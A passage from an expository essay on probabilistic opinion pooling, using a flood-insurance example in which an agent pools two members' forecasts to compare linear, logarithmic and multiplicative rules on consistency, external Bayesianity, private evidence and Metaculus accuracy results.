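The weights must also be the same for every event, which is awkward if members know about different things. Suppose Ben is an expert on major floods and Ana on minor ones, so the agent gives each a weight of 0.8 on their own subject and 0.2 on the other's. The pooled probabilities are 0.092 for a minor flood and 0.322 for a major one. With equal weights, "no flood" gets 0.700, so the three probabilities add up to 1.114. The agent could instead give "no flood" the remaining 0.586. But if Ben moved 0.10 of his probability from a major flood to a minor one, "no flood" would rise to 0.646, although neither member had changed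 their probability of a flood.

If the agent gives up unanimity preservation, it has a little more freedom. It could give Ana and Ben weights of 0.4 each and give the remaining 0.2 to the river's historical record, which puts the chance of a flood at 0.10. The group's probability of a flood is then 0.26, whether the agent adds probabilities before or after pooling. But if Ana and Ben both said 0.50, the group's probability would be 0.42.

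*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) treats marginalization consistency as a fault. In its example, someone consulting two professors suspects that many professors are eccentric, so they also ask each one whether Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial. A professor who gives this a positive probability loses all credibility and should get weight 0 on the serious questions, while the other gets weight 1. A linear pool with fixed weights keeps the same weights whatever the professors answer. The example gives the agent a good reason to look at everything Ana and Ben report before setting their weights. But the weights then depend on which questions the agent asked, so the full guarantee no longer holds. The agent can still keep its probabilities coherent by using the same weights for every event.

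### Moving the result by rewriting the list

With a logarithmic pool, whoever writes the list of outcomes can influence the decision. The pooled probability of a major flood is 0.076, too low for the agent to buy the policy that Ben wants. Suppose Ben persuades the agent to divide "no flood" into "dry season" and "wet season without a flood". Ana gives these 0.80 and 0.10, and Ben gives them 0.05 and 0.45. Because they disagree about rainfall, the pooled probability of "no flood" falls and those of the other outcomes rise. Ana could respond by dividing "major flood" by cause. If she gives dam failure 0.009 and snowmelt 0.001, and Ben gives them 0.04 and 0.36, the pooled probability of a major flood falls again.

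| List of outcomes | Major flood, logarithmic | Major flood, linear |
|---|---|---|
| No flood, minor flood, major flood | 0.076 | 0.205 |
| The same, with "no flood" split by rainfall | 0.111 | 0.205 |
| The same, with "major flood" also split by cause | 0.070 | 0.205 |

Ben's change makes the agent buy, and Ana's makes it decline again. Both have reported honestly throughout, so this is a different problem from misreporting. It can also arise by accident. An agent that borrowed a form with six grades of flood and a single line for "no flood" would probably estimate a lower flood risk than one that used a shorter form.

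Dietrich and List call this agenda manipulation and count resistance to it as a practical argument for eventwise independence. Under a linear pool, nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding "hail" to the list of outcomes. Dietrich and List also point out that a group can take its questions one at a time, which makes the work easier. However, a linear pool is not externally Bayesian unless one member has all the weight.

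### Compound events and premise-based pooling

Eventwise independence applies to every event, including combinations that nobody would normally consider together, such as Dietrich and List's example of "snow or wind". Suppose one member gives this 0.5 because she expects snow, and another gives it 0.5 because he expects wind. The group seems to have little reason to look only at the two 0.5s and ignore what each member thinks about snow and wind separately.

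The first part of Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2013) adds that people may be unable to judge combined events such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", because they would need a view on each event and on how the two are related. There are also too many combinations to judge. Two logically independent events generate 16 events, counting the impossible and the certain one, and five generate more than four billion. The paper therefore lets a group pool probabilities only for the events it cares about and their negations.

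The second part of Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2013) develops this into premise-based pooling. The group first pools the members' probabilities for each basic event, or premise, separately. The results then constrain the probabilities of compound events. For "rain and heat", the group would pool the members' probabilities of rain, pool their probabilities of heat, and combine the two using an estimate of their correlation. The members can also supply that estimate.

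Premise-based pooling can partly accommodate expertise that differs by topic. If the premises are logically unconnected, such as a flood and a rise in insurance premiums, the agent can give Ben more weight on one and Ana more weight on the other. This works if the agent only has to preserve shared certainty about a premise. It can fail if the agent must also preserve agreement about how the premises are related. Suppose both members are certain that a flood would push premiums up. Ana gives each event a probability of 0.1 and Ben gives each 0.6. If Ben has a weight of 0.8 on floods and Ana has a weight of 0.8 on premiums, the group gives a flood 0.50 and a rise in premiums 0.20, so it can't be certain that a flood would be followed by a rise.

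The original theorem applies again when the premises are more tightly linked, as with "no flood", "minor flood" and "major flood", exactly one of which must happen. Dietrich and List prove that a group that pools such premises one by one and preserves certainty about them must use a linear pool with the same weights for every premise. The premise-based approach resolves the objection about "snow or wind", but it doesn't make the logarithmic pool consistent on the flood table.

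There is also no formal test for which events are basic. Dietrich and List suggest counting an event as basic if a natural language can express it in a sentence without words such as "or", and they accept that this depends on the language. In the flood example, "some flood" could be short for "a minor or a major flood", but "a major flood" could equally be short for "a flood, and a severe one". An agent that took the second view would ask Ana and Ben for the probability of a flood, and then for the probability that a flood, if it came, would be major. The logarithmic pool gives a flood a probability of 0.25. Ana's probability that a flood would be major is 0.10 and Ben's is 0.80, which pool to 0.40. Multiplying the two pooled probabilities gives 0.10 for a major flood, which is exactly the probability at which the policy breaks even. Pooling all three outcomes at once gave 0.076.

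The linear pool is no safer here. It gives 0.30 and 0.45 in the two steps, which multiply to a probability of 0.135 for a major flood instead of 0.205. Marginalization consistency ensures that pooled probabilities add up correctly, but it doesn't prevent this error when an agent averages conditional probabilities.

### When independent events become correlated

The linear pool has a cost of its own. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Bill and Sue, who are thinking about a biased coin and today's weather. Bill gives heads 0.25 and rain 0.70. Sue gives heads 0.60 and rain 0.40. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather, so each multiplies to get the probability of a combination. The linear pool of the four combinations doesn't have this property:

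| Combination | Bill | Sue | Linear pool | Product of the pooled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and rain | 0.175 | 0.240 | 0.2075 | 0.23375 |
| Tails and rain | 0.525 | 0.160 | 0.3425 | 0.31625 |
| Heads and no rain | 0.075 | 0.360 | 0.2175 | 0.19125 |
| Tails and no rain | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.2325 | 0.25875 |

The pool gives heads a probability of 0.425 overall, but 0.377 if it rains and 0.483 if it doesn't. For two members with weights w and 1 − w, the gap between the pooled probability of both events and the product is

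w(1 − w) × (difference between the members on one event) × (difference on the other).

Here it is 0.25 × (−0.35) × 0.30 = −0.02625. It is zero only if one member has all the weight or both members give the same probability to at least one of the events.

The correlation makes some sense if the linear pool represents uncertainty about whether Bill or Sue is right about everything. Bill expected both rain and tails, so rain is evidence that Bill is right, and therefore evidence for tails. If being right about the weather is no sign of being right about coins, the correlation is just a by-product of averaging.

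Elkin and Pettigrew argue that it can cost the group money. A bookmaker offers to buy four bets from Bill and Sue, one on each combination, each paying $1,000 if it wins. The prices are $207.50, $316.25, $191.25 and $232.50, in the order of the table. Bill and Sue receive $947.50 in total. Exactly one combination must occur, so they pay out $1,000 and lose $52.50 whatever happens.

But the group doesn't have to accept these bets. The bookmaker took the prices for the first and last bets from the linear pool and the prices for the middle two from the products. A group that acts on the linear pool thinks the second bet is worth $342.50 and will refuse to sell it for $316.25. The four prices add up to $1,000 if they all come from the pool, or if they all come from the products. Bill and Sue lose only because they use the pool for some bets and insist on independence for others. An agent could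 easily make this mistake if one part of its software pooled the combinations and another part multiplied separate forecasts. That is a reason to use one set of probabilities throughout, such as the linear pool's.

The linear pool can cost Bill and Sue money in a different choice. Suppose the agent acting for them can pay $430 for a contract that pays $1,000 on heads. The pool values the contract at $425, so the agent declines. If it first learned that the day would be dry, the pool would value the contract at about $483 and the agent would buy. The agent would therefore pay up to $24 for a weather report before betting on the coin, even though Bill and Sue would both say that the report was useless for that purpose.

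The logarithmic pool keeps the coin and the rain independent if the list contains only the four combinations. But it can lose that independence if someone splits one combination into parts about which the members disagree, because that combination then shrinks relative to the other three. Dietrich and List report that no linear, geometric or multiplicative pool preserves independence in general, unless it amounts to a dictatorship. They also doubt that a pool always should, because some independence is accidental. With a fair die, for example, "an even number" and "a two or lower" are independent only because the numbers happen to work out that way. They think it more plausible to preserve independence that reflects the causes at work, as with a coin and the weather.

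For a case like that, the agent can treat heads and rain as premises, pool each linearly, and multiply the results. This gives the last column of the table and preserves independence. It also gives "tails and no rain" a probability of 0.25875, which is higher than either member's. The agent would therefore pay $250 for a bet that returns $1,000 on that combination, although Bill thinks the bet is worth $225 and Sue $240. It would be strange for an agent representing them to buy a bet they both consider overpriced, so the agent should multiply only when the shared judgement of independence matters more than staying within the range of the members' forecasts.

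### Fixing the outcomes before the reports

A logarithmic pool can expose an agent to a sure loss if the agent applies it separately to each question. Suppose the agent pools forecasts for "flood or no flood", then "minor flood or not", then "major flood or not". It gets probabilities of 0.750 for no flood, 0.095 for a minor flood and 0.076 for a major one, which add up to 0.921. The agent considers all three of the corresponding prices fair, so a bookmaker could buy a $1,000 bet on each outcome from it for about $921 in total. The bookmaker would collect $1,000 whichever outcome occurs, and the agent would lose about $79.

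To fix this, the agent draws up a list of outcomes and gets Ana and Ben to accept it before either reports a probability. Each then reports a probability for every outcome. The agent pools these reports once and adds the pooled probabilities to find the probability of any larger event, instead of pooling that event separately. For the fund, the probability of "some flood" is then 0.191 in every decision.

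Elkin and Pettigrew consider a list of outcomes detailed enough to include everything any member cares about. Such a list would settle, in theory, how finely to divide the outcomes, but nobody could write one. Even the choice to carry an umbrella can depend on the size of the raindrops and the quality of one's shoes. The number of outcomes also doubles with every yes-or-no question, so ten questions produce 1,024 combinations.

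A workable rule is to separate two outcomes only if some option the agent may choose would turn out differently for the members under one than under the other. If the flood policy is the agent's only decision, "major flood" and "no major flood" are enough. "Minor flood" belongs on the list if the agent may also have to decide whether to buy sandbags. Rainfall without a flood doesn't belong on the list. The cause of a flood doesn't either, unless the policy excludes dam failures.

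Quantities such as the height of the river need fixed intervals. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight experts about the flow of steel through the US economy. For quantities with known limits, they recommend asking experts how likely the true value is to fall in each of several fixed intervals, which people seem to find easier than naming quantiles. Fixed intervals also suit pooling, because everyone's probabilities refer to the same outcomes. If a quantity has no upper limit, they suggest asking the expert for one before setting the intervals. An agent with several experts would need to use their limits to set one shared set of intervals before asking for probabilities.

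The agent may need to change the list of outcomes later. It can safely remove an outcome under the logarithmic pool because, as Roche explains, the ratios between the remaining outcomes' probabilities stay the same. If an engineer showed that a minor flood was impossible, a major flood would get a probability of 0.086 whether the agent removed the minor flood before or after pooling.

Adding a distinction is harder. Suppose the insurer announces that the policy won't cover dam failures, and Ana and Ben divide the risk of a major flood by cause as they did above. A logarithmic pool of the longer list would cut the probability of a major flood from 0.076 to 0.047, though neither of them thinks it any less likely. The agent can instead keep the 0.076 and pool only their views on what would cause a major flood if one occurred. Those views balance, so each cause gets half, or 0.038. With a linear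 pool, the agent can pool the new list directly, and the total for a major flood will still be 0.205.

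## External Bayesianity and the timing of updates

Ana and Ben accept the same likelihoods for a high autumn reading on the upstream gauge: 0.2 for no flood, 0.4 for a minor flood and 0.8 for a major one. External Bayesianity requires the agent to get the same answer whether it pools their updated forecasts or updates the pool it already has. Each row below multiplies a set of probabilities by the likelihoods:

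| Multiplied by the likelihoods | No flood | Minor flood | Major flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | 0.180 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.224 |
| Ben's forecast | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.460 |
| Linear pool | 0.140 | 0.038 | 0.164 | 0.342 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.162 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.269 |

Dividing by the totals gives the updated probabilities. Ana's probability of a major flood becomes 0.036 and Ben's 0.696, which average 0.366. But if the agent updates the linear pool directly, it gets 0.164/0.342 = 0.480.

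For the logarithmic pool, the square roots of the products of Ana's and Ben's updated probabilities are 0.4180, 0.1182 and 0.1576. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a major flood a probability of 0.227. Updating the pool directly gives 0.061/0.269, which is also 0.227.

The difference matters if the insurer has also read the gauge and now charges $40,000 for the policy, because buying is then worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.40. An agent using the linear pool buys the policy if it pools Ana's and Ben's forecasts and then updates the result, but declines if Ana and Ben update before pooling.

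Whoever controls when the reading comes out can therefore choose the decision without lying. An insurer who wants to sell the policy would hold the reading back until the agent had pooled the forecasts. Someone who wanted to save the fund's money would publish it before Ana and Ben reported. Dietrich and List, who cite examples of this in Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* (1968), add that the person choosing the moment may simply be trying to improve the group's opinion. The agent itself may be best placed to influence the decision this way, since it often decides when to ask for forecasts and when to check the gauge.

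The order of pooling and updating can also matter after the event. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company that is liable for an injury if its board, as a group, thought the injury likely enough. If the board's probability depends on whether the court pools the members' probabilities before or after updating them, the finding of liability looks arbitrary.

An agent that pools afresh after each piece of news can even lose money for certain. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, notes that any group that fails to update by Bayes' rule faces this danger. Suppose that before the gauge is read, a bookmaker offers the agent a contract that pays $1,000 if there is a major flood, with a full refund if the reading is not high. The agent buys it for $480, its value under the linear pool. The agent also buys, for $39, a side bet that pays $114 on a high reading, to which the pool assigns a probability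 of 34.2%. If the reading is not high, the agent gets its $480 back and loses the $39. If the reading is high, the agent pools Ana's and Ben's new forecasts, values the contract at $366 and sells it back at that price. It loses $114 on the contract and collects $114 from the side bet, so it is down the $39 it paid for that bet.

### Why the logarithmic pool passes

Write L(j) for the likelihood of outcome j. Updating turns each member's p(j) into p(j) × L(j), divided by that member's total. The logarithmic pool raises these to the members' weights and multiplies them, which gives

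p₁(j)^w₁ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ × L(j)^(w₁ + … + wₙ),

apart from a constant that disappears in rescaling. Because the weights add up to one, the last factor is just L(j). The expression is then the old pool multiplied by the likelihood, which is what updating the pool gives.

The multiplicative pool gives each member a weight of one, so the weights of two members total two. If both members update on a shared reading before pooling, its likelihood enters as L(j)² and the reading counts twice. With the river's historical record as the members' prior, this pool gave a major flood a probability of 0.246 before the reading. The probability rises to 0.525 if the agent updates the pool on the reading, but to 0.771 if Ana and Ben both update before pooling.

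Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless say that all multiplicative rules are externally Bayesian. Their definition covers only evidence that is itself an event on the list of outcomes, such as an engineer's proof that a minor flood is impossible. Such evidence has a likelihood of one for the outcomes it allows and zero for the rest, and squaring leaves those values unchanged. The gauge reading is not on the fund's list, so their result doesn't cover it.

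Shared evidence may also be uncertain. Ana and Ben might see the gauge through fog and think a high reading more likely but not certain. The usual way to update on such evidence is Jeffrey conditioning, which changes the probability of one event but preserves the relative probabilities of outcomes within that event and within its complement. Wagner (2010) proved that a pool is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning, provided the evidence is described by how much it multiplies the odds.

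To see why the proviso matters, suppose Ana and Ben each set their probability of a major flood to 0.50 after hearing a rumour. The logarithmic pool of their new forecasts gives the flood a probability of 0.502, instead of the 0.500 that results from making the same change to the pool directly. The gap is small here, but it shows that an agent should record how the evidence changed the odds as well as people's final probabilities.

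### How far the property singles out one rule

Genest proved in 1984 that logarithmic pools are externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. In 1986 Genest, McConway and Schervish characterised all the rules with both properties. Dietrich and List explain that these also include logarithmic pools whose weights depend on the forecasts, as long as the weights stay the same when everyone updates on shared evidence.

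The flood example shows how that can happen. Before the reading, Ben's odds of a major flood against no flood are 72 times Ana's. The reading multiplies both people's odds by four, so the ratio stays at 72. A rule that gave Ben a weight of 0.6 when this ratio was above 50, and 0.5 otherwise, would pass the test.

Genest and colleagues needed further axioms to narrow the pools down to those with fixed weights, and Dietrich and List call these axioms technical and not very compelling in their own right. Dietrich later found a simpler route. The older work required likelihoods above zero, but Dietrich also lets shared evidence rule outcomes out. He adds two conditions: if every member thinks all outcomes equally likely, the group must think so too, and tiny changes in the members' forecasts must not make the pooled forecast jump. Only logarithmic pools with fixed weights then remain, provided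 there are at least three outcomes and at least one that every member thinks possible.

External Bayesianity does not determine what those weights should be. A logarithmic pool satisfies it whether Ana's weight is 0.99 or 0.50.

### The conflict with marginalization consistency

Only linear pools combine marginalization consistency with unanimity preservation when there are three or more outcomes. To see which of them are externally Bayesian, let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities that two members gave the evidence before seeing it, and let q₁ and q₂ be their updated probabilities of some event. Updating a linear pool with weights w and 1 − w gives a higher answer than pooling the updated forecasts by

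w(1 − w)(m₁ − m₂)(q₁ − q₂) / [wm₁ + (1 − w)m₂].

For Ana and Ben this is 0.25 × (−0.236) × (−0.660)/0.342, or 0.114, the gap between 0.366 and 0.480. The gap is zero only if one member has all the weight, both members gave the evidence the same probability, or both agree about the event once they have the evidence. Madansky proved this in 1964. An agent can't count on either kind of agreement, so a linear pool is externally Bayesian in general only if it is a dictatorship, which always copies one member.

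Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no non-dictatorial rule that preserves unanimity has both properties. The agent has to give one of them up, at least if it wants a single probability for each outcome. The two properties don't conflict on a single yes-or-no question, because merging its two outcomes leaves nothing to forecast.

Keeping a set of probabilities avoids the conflict. If the agent keeps every linear pool of Ana's and Ben's forecasts, from all the weight on Ana to all the weight on Ben, its probability of a major flood after the reading ranges from 0.036 to 0.696, whether it pools or updates first. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, show that this method also commutes with several other kinds of updating, and that no rule returning a single distribution is as versatile. But the break-even probability, now 0.40, is again inside the range.

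### Changing the weights of a linear pool

A linear pool can commute with updating if its weights change with the evidence. Raiffa showed that the agent must multiply each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to the evidence, then rescale. Ana assigned a probability of 0.224 to a high reading, and Ben assigned 0.460. Their weights move from 0.50 each to 0.112/0.342 = 0.33 for Ana and 0.230/0.342 = 0.67 for Ben. Pooling their updated forecasts with these weights gives 0.33 × 0.036 + 0.67 × 0.696, which is 0.480 when computed with unrounded values and matches the updated pool.

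Elkin and Pettigrew think the shift is reasonable in itself. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert, but Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday and Fang thinks she very probably lost. The newspaper then reports that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should get more weight, which a requirement of fixed weights would prevent. On this view, failing external Bayesianity is not a serious objection to linear pooling.

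That argument is about accuracy, and it is weaker for a pool meant to be fair. Ana has a weight of 0.50 because half of the money is hers, and the gauge hasn't changed that. A second high reading, independent of the first once the outcome is given, would cut her weight to 0.16. (The same arithmetic moves priority between principals who want different things, a problem for agents that act for them over time.)

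The agent can get the same result by pooling once, at the start, and updating that pool whenever shared evidence arrives. It needs the new weights only if members send updated forecasts, and it then has to know the probability each member gave the evidence beforehand. If all members used the published likelihoods, the agent can recover that probability by dividing each probability in the member's updated forecast by the corresponding likelihood, adding up the results and taking the reciprocal. Ana's total is 4.46, so she gave the evidence a probability of 1/4.46, or 0.224. This method fails if a likelihood is zero, or if a member also revised their forecast for another reason without saying so.

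With a linear pool, the agent also has to specify the date on which its weights apply. Weights that are equal before the gauge reading become unequal after it, and Ana and Ben had already seen other evidence about the river before the autumn reading. Someone who can choose the date on which the weights are equal has much the same power as someone who can choose when the news arrives. The agent should therefore fix both the weights and the date before it learns anything that would show which forecaster they favour. A logarithmic pool needs no such date, because shared evidence does not change its weights.

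Changing the weights helps when members disagree about the evidence. If Ben thinks the gauge is broken and reads high half the time regardless of the river's level, his forecast stays at 0.40 and he gives the reading a probability of 0.50. The weights become 0.31 for Ana and 0.69 for Ben, and the agent gets a pooled probability of 0.287 for a major flood without having to decide whether the gauge works. External Bayesianity, as Madansky and Genest used it, does not cover this case because it assumes that everyone updates on the same likelihoods.

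### When each member has separate evidence

External Bayesianity is a sensible requirement when everyone learns the same thing. Dietrich and List argue that it is no longer compelling when each member's evidence is private. If Ana and Ben read different gauges, the group should take both readings into account, but a rule that counts L(j) only once discards one.

The logarithmic pool averages samples instead of adding them, as it did with the two test runs of an AI model. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Taj sees a coin of unknown bias land heads 20 times in 100 tosses, and Ursula sees 80 heads in 200 other tosses. If they started with the same prior, the equally weighted logarithmic pool of their updated opinions is what that prior would become after 50 heads in 150 tosses. Their combined sample is twice as large, with 100 heads in 300 tosses. With a flat prior, the pool's best guess of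 the bias is almost the same as the full sample would give, but its standard deviation is 0.038 instead of 0.027, so an agent betting on the coin would be too cautious.

The linear pool can also misrepresent a group's combined evidence. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people with flat priors who each toss the same coin 20 times, one getting 5 heads and the other 15. Their combined 20 heads in 40 tosses suggest a fair coin, but averaging their updated opinions produces a curve with a peak near each person's result and a dip in the middle, the region the combined evidence supports most.

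Multiplication counts all the tosses, but it counts a shared prior twice. Suppose Taj and Ursula's common prior is equivalent to 50 heads in 100 earlier tosses. Their combined evidence should then be equivalent to 150 heads in 400 tosses, making the most probable bias 37.5%. The plain product gives 200 in 500, making the most probable bias 40%. The logarithmic pool gives 100 in 250, also 40%, because it takes the square root of the product, which flattens the curve without moving its peak. Only dividing the product by the prior gives 150 in 400.

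This is the same correction the flood example needed. Dietrich and List derive the multiplicative pool from individualwise Bayesianity, an axiom for private evidence. It requires the result to be the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Suppose only Ben has read the gauge. With the river's record as prior, the multiplicative pool gives a major flood a probability of 0.525 whether he updates alone before the pooling or tells the agent afterwards. The logarithmic pool gives 0.227 if he tells the agent afterwards, which counts the reading in full, but 0.136 if he updates alone, because his weight of 0.5 then reduces the likelihoods to their square roots.

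Dietrich and List prove that the multiplicative pools are the only rules with this property. The argument starts from P₀, the pool that results when every member gives all outcomes the same probability. From there, a member can reach any forecast by updating on a likelihood equal to that forecast. Under the axiom, each such update multiplies the pool by the same likelihood. After Ana updates, the pool is proportional to P₀ × p₁. After Ben updates, it is proportional to P₀ × p₁ × p₂, and so on through the group. The result is the multiplicative pool, with only P₀ left to choose.

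The prior can change the direction of the correction as well as its size. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, asks what a group should think if every member gives a hypothesis 70%. Suppose there are two members, and their evidence is independent given whether the hypothesis is true. If both began at 50%, the answer is 84%. If both began at 70%, it is 70%. If both began at 90%, each has found evidence against the hypothesis, and the answer is 38%. So the agent should ask each member for two forecasts, one from before they saw their private evidence and one from after. It doesn't need the evidence itself, which may be hard to put into words, such as a suspicious smile seen by a juror.

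Members may not share a prior. In that case, Dietrich and List suggest treating the priors as different readings of the same background information, combining them with a logarithmic pool, and updating the result on everyone's private evidence. An agent that can't find out the priors can still use the plain product, which Pettigrew and Weisberg show amounts to multiplying the two priors and updating on all the evidence. They think this is acceptable if the other person's prior reflects real insight. It would be a poor choice for Ana and Ben, who both started from the river's record. If the agent knows neither the priors nor the evidence, it may have to extremize by an amount fitted to past forecasts.

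### The order in which the agent consults people

Forecasts may also reach the agent one at a time and on different questions. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, study a reader who combines a columnist's forecast for one election with their own, then adjusts their other opinions by Jeffrey conditioning. The reader then does the same with a second columnist's forecast for a second election. If the order of reading is irrelevant, it shouldn't affect the reader's final opinions.

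In the paper's example, the reader begins with a probability of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first does, 0.2 that only the second does, and 0.4 that neither does. The first columnist gives the first candidate 80%, and the second gives the second candidate 60%. With multiplication, the reader's probability for the first candidate rises from 40% to 73% after the first columnist's column. After both columns, the probability that both candidates win is 18/29, or 62%, in either order. With averaging, the first columnist's column raises the reader's probability for the first candidate to only 60%, and the final probability that both win is 45.6% if the reader starts with the first columnist but 47.9% if they start with the second.

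Multiplication works because each column multiplies the four probabilities by fixed numbers, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that no other rule that meets four conditions works in general. Two forecasts of one half must combine to one half, and swapping the two people's forecasts must make no difference. The result must rise with the reader's own forecast when the columnist says one half, and it must change continuously with the forecasts. Linear, geometric and harmonic averages meet all four conditions, but their results depend on the order of the columns.

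The result applies to equally competent and equally informed sources. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that order should sometimes matter, as when a pundit gives wild answers if someone else is interviewed first. A more common problem for an agent is shared evidence. If both columnists relied on the same poll, multiplication counts that poll twice in either order, so getting the same answer from both orders doesn't show that the answer is right.

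### Putting the evidence on the list

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the logarithmic pool even for private evidence. They assume that members share a prior and learn only true events in the outcome space. Under these assumptions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule that always gives the supra-Bayesian answer, which comes from updating the prior on what the members' reports reveal.

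Suppose Ana and Ben share a prior of 0.60 for a dry season, 0.30 for a wet season without a flood, 0.08 for a minor flood and 0.02 for a major one. Ana learns that the season won't be dry. Ben learns that a new levee will stop any minor flood. That leaves a major flood and a wet season without a flood, with prior odds of 1 to 15, so the probability of a major flood should be 0.0625. The logarithmic pool of their updated forecasts gives exactly this value. It assigns zero probability to any outcome that either person has ruled out, and it counts the prior once because its weights add up to one. The linear pool gives 0.036. The uncorrected product gives 0.004 because it counts the prior twice.

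Taj and Ursula's tosses don't fit this setting, since their list contains only possible biases of the coin, and no sequence of tosses rules any of the biases between zero and one out. Dietrich's classification of group Bayesianism turns on this difference. It asks whether the evidence is an event on the list and who learns it, which gives six cases. In each case, under the two mild conditions described earlier or fewer, a pool can follow Bayes' rule only if it multiplies the members' probabilities raised to fixed weights. The cases differ in what those weights may be:

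| Evidence | Everyone learns it | One member learns it | Any number may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event on the list | At least one weight above zero | Every weight above zero | Every weight above zero |
| Evidence not on the list | Weights add up to one | Every weight is one | No rule works |

The last entry follows from the two beside it, since the weights of two or more people can't all be one and also add up to one. Ana's and Ben's updated forecasts of 0.036 and 0.696 show why. If they both read the same gauge, updating the logarithmic pool of their original forecasts once gives a major flood a probability of 0.227. If they read separate gauges that are independent given the outcome, the agent should update that pool twice, which gives 0.491. At a premium of $40,000, the agent should decline in the first case and buy in the second, even though it receives the same forecasts in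 both.

Dietrich points out that the impossibility arises only because the list is too short. The agent can add the gauge to the list in advance, so that Ana and Ben give probabilities to "high reading and major flood" and the other five combinations. Because they agree on the likelihoods, this doesn't change the logarithmic pool's forecast for the river. When the gauge reads high, anyone who sees it gives zero probability to the three combinations without a high reading. The pooled probability of a major flood is then 0.227, whether Ben alone has seen the gauge or both of them have. With two gauges on the list, the pooled probability is 0.491 when Ana has seen one and Ben the other.

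However, every new gauge doubles the length of the list. Elkin and Pettigrew remark that an agent who is going to collect forecasts in such detail would find it easier to ask people for their evidence. The fund would then ask Ana and Ben which gauges they have read, pool the forecasts they held beforehand, and update once for each separate reading.

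## Choosing a rule without a track record

Suppose this is the fund's first season. The agent has no past forecasts from Ana or Ben to score, so it needs a fixed rule, meaning one that isn't fitted to their record. It can look at how well fixed rules have done on other people's forecasts. It can also look for a rule that limits how badly it can do, whatever evidence Ana and Ben based their forecasts on.

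### Why some comparisons find no difference

In 1978 David Seaver tested 11 groups of four people on 100 general-knowledge questions. The mean of their probabilities did about as well as the geometric mean of their odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no question.

The individual probabilities in that experiment lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar answers. Reports of 0.20 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.40, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.38. The largest gap for two reports in that range occurs at 0.05 and about 0.73, where the mean is 0.39 and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.27. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, simulated groups of ten forecasters. When nearly all the reports lay between 10% and 90%, the two rules typically differed by no more than three percentage points. When the reports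 ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap could reach 18 points.

When two rules give similar forecasts, an agent needs many questions to tell which is more accurate. If one rule gives exactly the right probability and the other is off by d, the second rule's expected Brier score is worse by d². (Brier scores in this section count only the "yes" side, so always saying 50% scores 0.25. Lower scores are better.) For a gap of three percentage points, the expected difference is 0.0009, which is far smaller than the variation due to chance. If each event has a probability of 30%, the agent would need about 3,700 independent questions before the expected difference was twice its standard error. With a gap of ten points, it would need about 340.

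The rules diverge when some reports are close to zero or one. Sevilla takes four published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war (1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%). Their mean is 1.10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.84%. The difference is under 0.3 percentage points, but someone offered insurance at 1% of the loss would buy it under the first rule and decline it under the second. The gap is much wider for Ana's 0.01 and Ben's 0.40, which combine to 0.205 under the first rule and 0.076 under the second.

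### The Metaculus comparisons

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast public questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. In 2021 a forecaster who writes as Simon M scored several rules on the roughly 850 yes-or-no questions the site had resolved. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. A slightly later run covered first 856 questions and then only the latest 330 of them. Both runs gave newer forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does. The log scores here have their sign reversed, so lower is better for them too.

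| Rule | Brier, 856 questions | Brier, latest 330 | Log, 856 questions | Log, latest 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.370 | 0.290 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.091 | 0.380 | 0.294 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.391 | 0.310 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the gaps are small. On the full set, replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds improved the Brier score by 0.006 (about 5%). On the recent questions, the improvement was 0.004, and the median scored almost as well as the top-ranked method. By log score, the mean was worse than the geometric mean of odds by 0.021 on the full set and 0.020 on the recent questions.

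Giving newer forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule. In Simon M's first run, on 847 questions, switching from equal weights to recency weights improved the score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.130 to 0.116 and that of the arithmetic mean from 0.138 to 0.122. An agent can use this finding without knowing anyone's past accuracy. It should ask members with old forecasts to update them before it chooses a pooling rule.

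Satopää and colleagues had already found in 2014 that the geometric mean of odds did better than the mean and the median, using 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters. The agreement between the two comparisons is some evidence for the geometric mean of odds, but there are reasons to be cautious about applying them to Ana and Ben.

The logarithmic pool is usually more extreme than the mean, so it gains whenever a crowd is underconfident. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. Sevilla tested whether this explained the logarithmic pool's lead by extremizing both pools, each by the amount that would have worked best in hindsight. Their Brier scores were then identical, though the logarithmic pool still had a better log score. Much of its lead may therefore have come from being more extreme, and an agent with past results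 can extremize the mean too.

Simon M's data also contained no probabilities below 1% or above 99%, so the logarithmic pool's worst failure, in which one careless report of 0.0001 overwhelms all the others, could not occur. A typical question had dozens of forecasters, so a single report had little influence, whereas each report in a two-member fund has half the weight.

### The rule that won because of a bias

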